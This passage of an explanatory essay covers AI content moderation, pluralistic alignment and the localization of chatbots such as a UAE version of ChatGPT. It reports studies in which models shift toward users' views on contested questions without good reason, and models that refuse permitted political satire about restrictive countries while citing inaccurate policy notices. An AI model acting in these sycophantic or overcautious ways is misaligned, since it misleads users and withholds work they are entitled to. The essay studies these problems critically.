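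### Standards that nobody wrote down

Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons why official rules did not improve ChatGPT's average score. Most violations are things like incivility and spam, which ChatGPT already identifies as unacceptable, and the rules often don't reveal the standards behind the remaining removals.

The researchers tried to recover these unwritten standards from past removals. For each community, they trained a model that splits a comment into two parts, scores each part separately and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed it. Because the model learns to score fragments, the researchers could use it to test how strongly single phrases were associated with removal. In r/politics, "Russian" scored 0.96, compared with an average of 0.56 across communities, because users there were accusing each other of being Russian spies. "Holy shit" scored 0.84 in r/history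 and 0.51 in r/politics.

Moderators could read such a list and decide whether it reflects what they want. But the list would be a poor filter, because the same phrase can appear in both an accusation and a news report. When the model classified comments using only three-word fragments, its F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

Another way to use past decisions is to look up similar cases when a new comment arrives. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. For each PluRule comment, they found the five most similar earlier comments from the same community and showed the model what moderators had decided about them. The table gives the share of answers exactly right.

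| Model and communities | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, six largest communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Jev, full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Laya, six largest communities | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Laya, full test set | 35.8% | 37.1% |

In the six largest communities, access to past decisions raised the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule from 37% to 62% and barely changed its accuracy on compliant comments. The gain was smaller on the full test set, probably because only 861 of its 1,989 communities had any examples in the training data to look up. Laya hardly improved, so a developer can't assume that every model will make good use of past decisions.

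*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that relies on an editable library of past cases. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases, and the system starts following the new policy without retraining. On Bluesky, Gemini 3.5 did about as well with past cases (F1 of 0.59) as with written rules, but Majumdar and colleagues found that using past cases took about three times as much money and time. Past cases can also preserve old inconsistencies and biases, so someone has to review the library.

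### Is it enough to give a model the rules?

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that even a model that scored well on these tests would not adequately replace a community's moderators.

Part of their argument is that models don't follow written instructions reliably and that users can phrase comments to manipulate them. Commercial models also give the model developer's instructions priority over those of the website that uses the model. The developer's instructions might therefore override a community's rule permitting insults.

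The other part is about self-government. Volunteer moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as norms change. If a model takes over everyday decisions, moderators lose the experience they need to do this well. They may also start writing rules the model can apply, rather than the ones the community wants. A model can't take responsibility for a decision, so Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist human moderators.

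Reddit has been testing a tool called Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities. According to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026), a language model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. Moderators still write the rules. They can try a rule on old posts before switching it on, read logs of what the system did, and choose whether it removes posts or only reports them.

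Those features address some of the concerns about accountability, but moderators who choose automatic removal will still get less practice at judging posts. Reddit has made the tool available to newly created communities and says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. New communities have no past decisions, so a model could use only their written rules.

### How pooled preferences become one answer

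Chatbots also answer many questions that no community has written a rule about. Developers usually train them on people's preferences between possible answers, and the standard method pools everyone's preferences.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the question "Is it offensive to call a friend 'cholo'?" Answer A says that it is usually affectionate, and 60 people prefer it. Answer B says that it is an insult, and 40 prefer that. A reward model then gives each answer a score that reproduces the split:

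share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's reward − B's reward))

A share of 60% means that A's reward is about 0.41 higher than B's. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible, which means giving answer A every time. The result would be the same if 51 or 99 people had preferred A.

In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose it started by giving each answer half the time. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained chatbot gives answer A 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. With a weight of 0.1, it gives answer A 98% of the time.

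In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what pooling discards by asking 20 Malaysians about 107 questions on which local views might differ. For example, Malaysia's independence could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Three people judged three answers to each question and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard at least one that most raters accepted.

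Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that several cultural viewpoints coexist. But the participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, so choosing a single winner is misleading, but it can't show that the discarded answers belong to particular cultures.

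When a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the choice of raters matters a great deal. In the "cholo" example, a panel with 60 people who preferred answer B would reverse what the chatbot tells everyone. Chua and colleagues cite 2026 research by Ali and others, which found that the demographic mix of raters, the rating scale and the way developers handle disagreement can each change how a trained model behaves.

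### Three aims for a pluralistic assistant

Researchers who want to avoid a single answer for everyone call their goal pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works in or near this field and distinguishes three aims. Here is how each would apply to the question about "cholo".

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of views that people reasonably hold. The assistant would explain that some people use the word with affection and others hear an insult.
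- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully following one specified view. If a forum's owners told the assistant to treat the word as a slur, it would do so consistently.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the same proportions as a population. If 60% of people found the word harmless, the assistant would say so 60% of the time.

The first aim suits someone who wants to understand a disagreement, and the second suits a community that has chosen its standard. The third is useful for predicting survey results, but someone who just wants to know whether to use the word would get an answer that depends on chance.

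A system can succeed at one aim and fail at another, and a good average can hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a population has two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reversed these figures would match the overall 50–50 split exactly but be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Developers therefore have to say whose views they are trying to match, and to test each group separately.

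Steering a model towards a group usually requires examples of the group's views. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* that a model can sometimes supply these itself. Their method searches for a consistent set of answers, meaning that the model can predict each answer from the others. They showed these answers to Llama 3.1 70B as examples and asked it to predict a country's most common answer to new survey questions. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey results. With examples that were equally accurate but less consistent, its accuracy was about eight points lower, no better than with no examples.

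The results behind the average differed by country. Predictions for Turkey and Jordan improved substantially, those for Nigeria and Russia showed no significant improvement, and those for Brazil got worse. In American data, the method improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents. For groups that the model had less information about, Mahbub and colleagues got better results by asking people the questions on which its predictions were least certain.

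Choosing answers because they fit together could also make a group look more uniform than it is. The test scores models on predicting each country's most common answer, so a model with a perfect score would still leave out the answers of large minorities, as national majority labels do.

### Telling each user what they want to hear

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object that all three aims concern a model's answers as a whole, while each user sees only their own conversation. Chatbots trained on people's preferences tend to agree with whoever they are talking to.

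Suppose 60 users tell a chatbot that "cholo" is harmless, 40 tell it that the word is an insult, and it agrees with all of them. Its answers match the population's views exactly, so it achieves distributional pluralism, but no user learns that anyone disagrees with them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose judging conversations by whether the chatbot admits that its view is one of several, points out when a user's claim is contested, and changes its position only when it has a reason to. In a small test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models often moved towards the user's view on contested questions and rarely gave a good reason. Both models are now old, and, as the researchers acknowledge, people will disagree about which reasons are good. But the objection doesn't depend on the test, because the "cholo" example shows that agreeing with everyone is enough to match a population's views.

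The objection is weaker when a community has openly chosen a standard. Members of a forum that treats "cholo" as a slur, for example, can read the rule and argue about it. The objection is stronger when a chatbot adjusts to each person without telling them. It would also apply to national versions of a chatbot if users didn't know how their version differed.

### When it is unclear whose rules apply

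A Reddit comment appears in a known community, but a chatbot or a site without separate forums may have to guess which community a user belongs to. Suppose 10% of users belong to community B and the system identifies each user's community correctly 90% of the time. Among 100 users, it will correctly place 9 of B's 10 members in B, but it will also place 9 of the other 90 there, so half of the people it treats as members of B will be outsiders. Imperfect guesses can still reduce total errors, as the earlier example of an ambiguous phrase showed, but some people will get the wrong rules because of how they write or what their name is.

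Even correctly guessing a user's group may reveal little about what they find acceptable, since national and demographic groups explain only a small part of the disagreement about offensive speech. A system that assumes every member of a group holds its most common view is stereotyping them. Asking users what they want avoids guessing, but it takes them effort and could let them opt out of rules that protect others.

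Making the groups narrower doesn't solve this, because there is less data about each one. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people by four age bands, two sexes and five religions gives 40 groups averaging 25 people each. If half of a group that size gives a particular answer, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Wu and Bodhwani warn that such fine divisions can lead a model to produce differences that the data don't support.

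People also belong to several communities, whose norms may conflict. A website can often avoid choosing between a user's identities by applying the rules of the community where they are posting. For example, someone who uses both r/RoastMe and r/santamonica is subject to each subreddit's rules when posting there. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such local rules unless the company that provides the chatbot sets them.

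Applying the rules of the place works less well when speech crosses from one community to another. Suppose someone copies the haircut joke from r/RoastMe, with the photo, into r/santamonica. The person in the photo invited insults only from r/RoastMe, so the Santa Monica rules seem right to apply. But if r/RoastMe's members mock a Santa Monica resident in their own forum, r/RoastMe's rules would protect the people joking, not their target. PluRule doesn't test cases like this, because it applies only the rules of the community where each comment appeared.

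## Who should set the norms, and which local norms should a system refuse?

A model given a community's rules will apply them even if they permit abuse of some members or forbid criticism of a government. Someone has to decide whose rules the system should apply and which rules it should refuse.

### Does a difference in norms make each norm right?

Norms about speech differ between communities. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) quotes a volunteer moderator who points out that "the C-word" is unacceptable in the United States and normal in Australia. Moral relativism is the further claim that a norm is right for the people who hold it because they hold it.

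The philosopher James Rachels argued in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986) that moral disagreement between societies doesn't prove that right and wrong depend on the society, because one of the societies may be mistaken. People once disagreed about the shape of the earth, but nobody concludes that it was flat for those who thought so.

A relativist can reply that people could measure the earth and eventually agreed, but no measurement will settle for an Australian and an American whether the word is acceptable. If people still disagree once they know all the facts, the best explanation may be that there is no single right answer. This reply is convincing for manners, where it often matters more that people share a rule than which rule they share. It is less convincing for a law against criticising a king, where disagreement may persist because the king benefits from the law and punishes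 people who object.

Relativists don't have to accept every norm. David Wong argued in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that more than one morality can be true, but that a true morality has to help people live and cooperate with each other, and some moralities don't.

Relativism gives a company no reason to defer to local norms unless the company's own culture already values deference. Many people find relativism appealing because it seems to imply that outsiders should leave other societies alone. Bernard Williams objected in *Morality* (1972) that "nobody should impose their norms on another society" is itself a universal rule, and relativists deny that such rules exist. A relativist could reply that tolerance is right only where people value it. But then a company from a country that believes in universal free speech would be right, by its own norms, to impose free speech on Thailand.

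It also doesn't specify whose norms count as local. People in the same country often disagree about what is offensive, so a "national norm" may be a majority view that millions of citizens reject.

### Local meanings under a global rule

Some apparent conflicts between norms are disagreements about what words mean. Much of the dispute over Facebook's removal of Palestinian posts was of this kind. A company can resolve such disagreements without taking a position on relativism.

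In 2022 Meta removed a Facebook post containing a slogan against Iran's supreme leader that translates as "death to Khamenei". Gizmodo reported that the Oversight Board overturned the decision because Meta had read the slogan literally, although people often use it to express political opposition. In a case from Myanmar, moderators thought a user had sworn at Chinese people. He was criticising the Chinese state, but Burmese uses the same word for a state and its people, according to Digital Watch's *Facebook Oversight Board orders the platform to restore post*.

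A Kenyan case concerned a term that Meta treated as a slur. The Oversight Board found that the term's ethnic overtones were not fixed and that it had several colloquial meanings. The Board told Meta to involve people from the country when it adds words to its slur lists or reviews them.

In all three cases Meta could have kept its worldwide rule and reached the right answer by understanding the words better. A fourth case came closer to a conflict of values. Meta removed pictures of Arabic words that people use to demean men they consider effeminate, which an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture had posted. The Oversight Board ruled that an exception to the hate speech policy covered the post, but people it consulted warned that it is difficult to declare a slur reclaimed for everyone. Even a company that understands Arabic well has to decide whether the comfort of people who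 reclaim a word should outweigh the discomfort of people it still hurts.

### One rule for everyone

Under a single worldwide rule, people have the same protection from abuse wherever they live, and two people arguing with each other from different countries must meet the same standard.

In June and July 2022, Blackwell held six online workshops with 33 people who worked on content moderation at companies, universities and non-profits. A journalist complained that Americans write most platform policies although most users live elsewhere. A researcher at Twitter said that Saudi Arabia and Finland have different ideas of what counts as an intimate image, but that moderation could not have a separate policy for each country.

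Companies can avoid imposing one culture's norms by enforcing only rules that almost everyone accepts. An academic in the workshops said that platforms end up "only moderating the stuff that is sort of universally agreed upon", such as racial epithets, and leaving less clear cases alone.

A rule that removes only what every community rejects might cover very little. Suppose three communities each consider four kinds of comment unacceptable, but only one kind is on all three lists. The rule removes that kind and leaves each community with three kinds it can't accept. If the company instead removes anything that at least one community rejects, and the lists have nothing else in common, it removes ten kinds. Each community would have allowed six of them.

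The workshops show how experienced practitioners understood the problem, but not how common it is. Most participants were Western, white and highly educated, and Blackwell already knew many of the industry participants. The workshops also took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter and cut its safety staff.

### The law of each country

A company that follows local law can say that it has no mandate to overrule a parliament. Laws are public, and citizens of a democracy can change them. A company with offices and staff in a country may also have little choice but to comply.

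Twitter hid some posts in one country and left them visible elsewhere. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined English posts from 2011 to 2020 that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. They used a language model to sort the posts by the likely reason they were withheld. The largest category was harmful content, such as racism and obscenity, in Germany and France, and political content in India and Turkey. One post withheld in Germany called refugees "invaders", while one withheld in India accused the country of using cluster bombs against civilians in Kashmir.

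The same policy of obeying local law removed mostly racism and similar content in some countries and mostly political speech in others. Software can learn to make both kinds of removal: Yadav and colleagues trained small language models to predict in which countries Twitter had withheld a post, and the best scored above 93 out of 100 for Germany and about 92 for Turkey. The study is limited because English posts are a poor sample of what Turks or Germans write, and because a model assigned the categories and the researchers checked only some by hand.

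A national law can also affect people in other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial language models with requests sent from Australia, including requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that punish it. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader.

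The Board could not tell why this happened. Some models' responses included a warning that such material could endanger people, which is a sensible concern for a protester in Bangkok but much less so for one in Brisbane. The models may also have learned the restrictions from their training data. The Associated Press describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that people don't generally consider China one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but a government may still influence them by shaping what people publish in its language.

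The Board used only a few prompts, and some of the models it tested have since been replaced by newer ones. The models were also no more likely to refuse to give an opinion about a restrictive government than about a permissive one. Still, the study shows that a company can't assume a country's speech laws will affect only people in that country.

### The community's rule or the user's choice

Many of Blackwell's participants wanted communities to have more control over their own spaces. People who write their own rules know what their words mean and can change a rule that works badly. A member of r/RoastMe chose to join and can easily leave.

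The argument that people accept a community's rules by staying is weaker when leaving is hard. People can't easily leave their country, first language or family's religion, so staying doesn't show that they accept the rules. A community's rules can also harm people who never joined, like the Santa Monica resident whom r/RoastMe's members might mock.

Letting each user choose the norms allows for differences between people within a community. OpenAI takes this approach for much of ChatGPT's behaviour. For example, ChatGPT should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default rule against abuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

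Personal settings work well for controlling what a user reads, but they can't determine what other people may say about that user. Someone who filters out insults against their ethnic group is still a target of those insults, and their neighbours and employer can read them.

### A universal minimum with local variation

Local law, community rules and personal choice all seem acceptable up to a point. A universal minimum is an attempt to define that point by ruling out some things everywhere and leaving the rest to countries, communities and users. Michael Walzer defended a similar idea in *Thick and Thin* (1994), arguing that people in very different societies recognise each other's protests against tyranny and torture, although their fuller moral views differ.

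Susan Benesch, who runs the Dangerous Speech Project, suggested in Blackwell's workshops that platforms could adopt universal definitions, as international law has done for many things, and moderate differently in different cultures. The Oversight Board takes its minimum standards from human rights law, mainly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. According to the UN committee that interprets the covenant, laws that punish criticism of a government are incompatible with it. Under UN principles for businesses, companies facing conflicting demands should "seek ways to honor" human rights.

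This minimum has the advantage that governments from every region negotiated it, rather than a company inventing it, and anyone can read it. However, some governments with very restrictive laws never agreed to be bound by it. China signed the covenant but did not ratify it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. Countries that did join disagree about hate speech. The covenant requires them to ban the advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but the United States ratified it with a reservation that protects American free speech law. Benesch herself worried that universal definitions would impose the ideas of "over-educated cultural elites from a few countries" on everyone else.

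These objections are stronger against a long list of universal rules than against a short one. A universal minimum is still the best of the five answers, because a company without one has to apply whatever rule a majority or a government gives it. The minimum should cover serious harms such as persecution, and let the people concerned set the rules on swearing and politeness. A fair process also helps. A product manager at Meta told Blackwell that people don't have to agree with every decision, but they have to respect how the company made it.

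### A norm that demeans people inside the community

Suppose a community has 100 members, 10 of whom are gay. The other 90 use a slur for gay people as an everyday insult and consider it harmless, but the 10 find it degrading. If the members' majority vote decides the label, the slur will be labeled harmless. Labels from community members can correct outsiders' mistakes, but here they would leave the 10 gay members without protection.

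In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that liberals should often support protecting a minority culture from the larger society's decisions, but should generally reject restrictions the culture places on its own members' freedom. A company can apply the same distinction to a comment filter. It should follow a community's own labels when they protect members from outsiders' mistakes, but not when they let the majority demean members who object. To decide how to label a slur for gay people, for example, the company should ask the community's gay members.

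A defender of the community could reply that choosing whom to ask already imposes a liberal norm. It does, but a random sample isn't neutral either, because it lets the majority decide. If a community's norms include each member's view of what is acceptable, the gay members' views are also local norms.

The problem is harder when people accept norms that outsiders find demeaning. A religious woman may want to follow rules about modest speech that apply only to women. A company has no reason to stop her, but it can refuse to enforce those rules on women who don't want them. It may struggle to identify those women, since people who would suffer for dissenting have good reason to keep quiet.

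A platform can refuse to apply a demeaning norm without deleting every statement of it. A chatbot could decline to write jokes that degrade gay people and still explain a religion's teaching on homosexuality. Clumsy enforcement can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In the case about Arabic words, Meta applied its rule against hate speech to remove a post in which a queer account discussed hatred of men like its followers.

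### A state that claims to speak for its people

Governments that restrict speech often say they are defending their people's values. Sometimes they may be right. Many Thais, for example, may sincerely want the law to protect their king from insult. But a law that punishes criticism of a ruler makes that claim hard to verify, because people who disagree can't safely say so.

Germany restricts speech too, for example by making Holocaust denial a crime. But Germans can campaign against that law, criticise the government that enforces it and vote for a party that would repeal it. This suggests that, whatever a company thinks of a restriction, it can ask whether the people who live under it can openly argue for changing it. If they can't, the company should treat the law as a demand from the government, not as evidence of what the public wants.

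A law can pass the test without being good. Democratic governments also try to influence what AI systems say. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. A ban on secret distortion would benefit users, but it would also give the regulator that decides which answers are distorted some power over the answers.

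A company that fails to comply may have to leave the country, and its users might then have only a chatbot that the state controls completely. That would be worse for them than a good chatbot with a few gaps, and it is the best argument for staying. The argument depends on users being able to tell where the gaps are, which OpenAI has promised to show them.

### ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

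OpenAI's policy on adapting its systems to different countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026), says that governments want AI that reflects local laws and culture, and that OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. Under the policy, localization may change language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented." If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The response will also mark anything added.

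The same day, the news outlet Semafor reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI's partner, G42, is an AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, the president's brother. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer.

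OpenAI's policy protects the balance of facts only in products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, so a chatbot that follows a monarchy's political line does not necessarily contradict it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how its models should behave, makes the same distinction.

| Commitment | Consumer products such as ChatGPT | Developers' products and organisations' accounts |
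|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Openness about significant changes to the model's behaviour, including those due to local law | Required | Encouraged |
| Localization never overrides the main rules, except to comply with the law | Required | Encouraged |

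A chatbot for government staff would probably fall in the right-hand column. The Model Spec also treats objectivity as a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. The UAE could therefore instruct its chatbot to argue for the country's policies without breaking OpenAI's rules. OpenAI does promise that, in consumer products, it will never use its own hidden instructions to deliberately make the model less objective.

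The prohibitions in the first row apply everywhere, but whether a chatbot breaks them may depend on who uses it. Few people would call it manipulation if officials used the chatbot to draft letters in line with government policy. The charge is much more plausible if the chatbot presents the government's position to schoolchildren as neutral fact.

Even the consumer version may not keep the balance of facts. Suppose a full answer about a ruler would contain five favourable facts and five critical ones, and the law forbids four of the critical ones. ChatGPT would give five favourable facts, one critical fact and a notice. Every fact would be accurate, but the answer would be more favourable to the ruler than the full one. The Model Spec allows this under its exception for legal compliance, but the February policy's sentence about balance doesn't mention that exception. The notice would still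 be valuable because users would know to look elsewhere for political criticism, though they wouldn't know how much was missing.

A notice also has to be accurate. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models produced notices citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about a leader in a freer country. If a model has absorbed a restriction from its training data, its output may not mention the restriction at all. OpenAI can't rely on the model alone to explain its omissions, so the company would need to keep its own record of what each government has required. The Board recommends that AI companies publish how they respond to such government requests.

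OpenAI has a financial interest in good relations with the UAE. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. The UAE was also the first partner in OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values", but the UAE has hereditary rulers and no political parties.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi while the company was seeking more money from investors in the region, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). One is for a system that checks permit and certificate applications against government rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, writes that the system is already used for food imports.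 Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a particular rule.

A separate five-year agreement will bring OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools through a subsidiary of G42. The announcement leaves unclear whether schools will get the global ChatGPT or a version that follows the government's political line.
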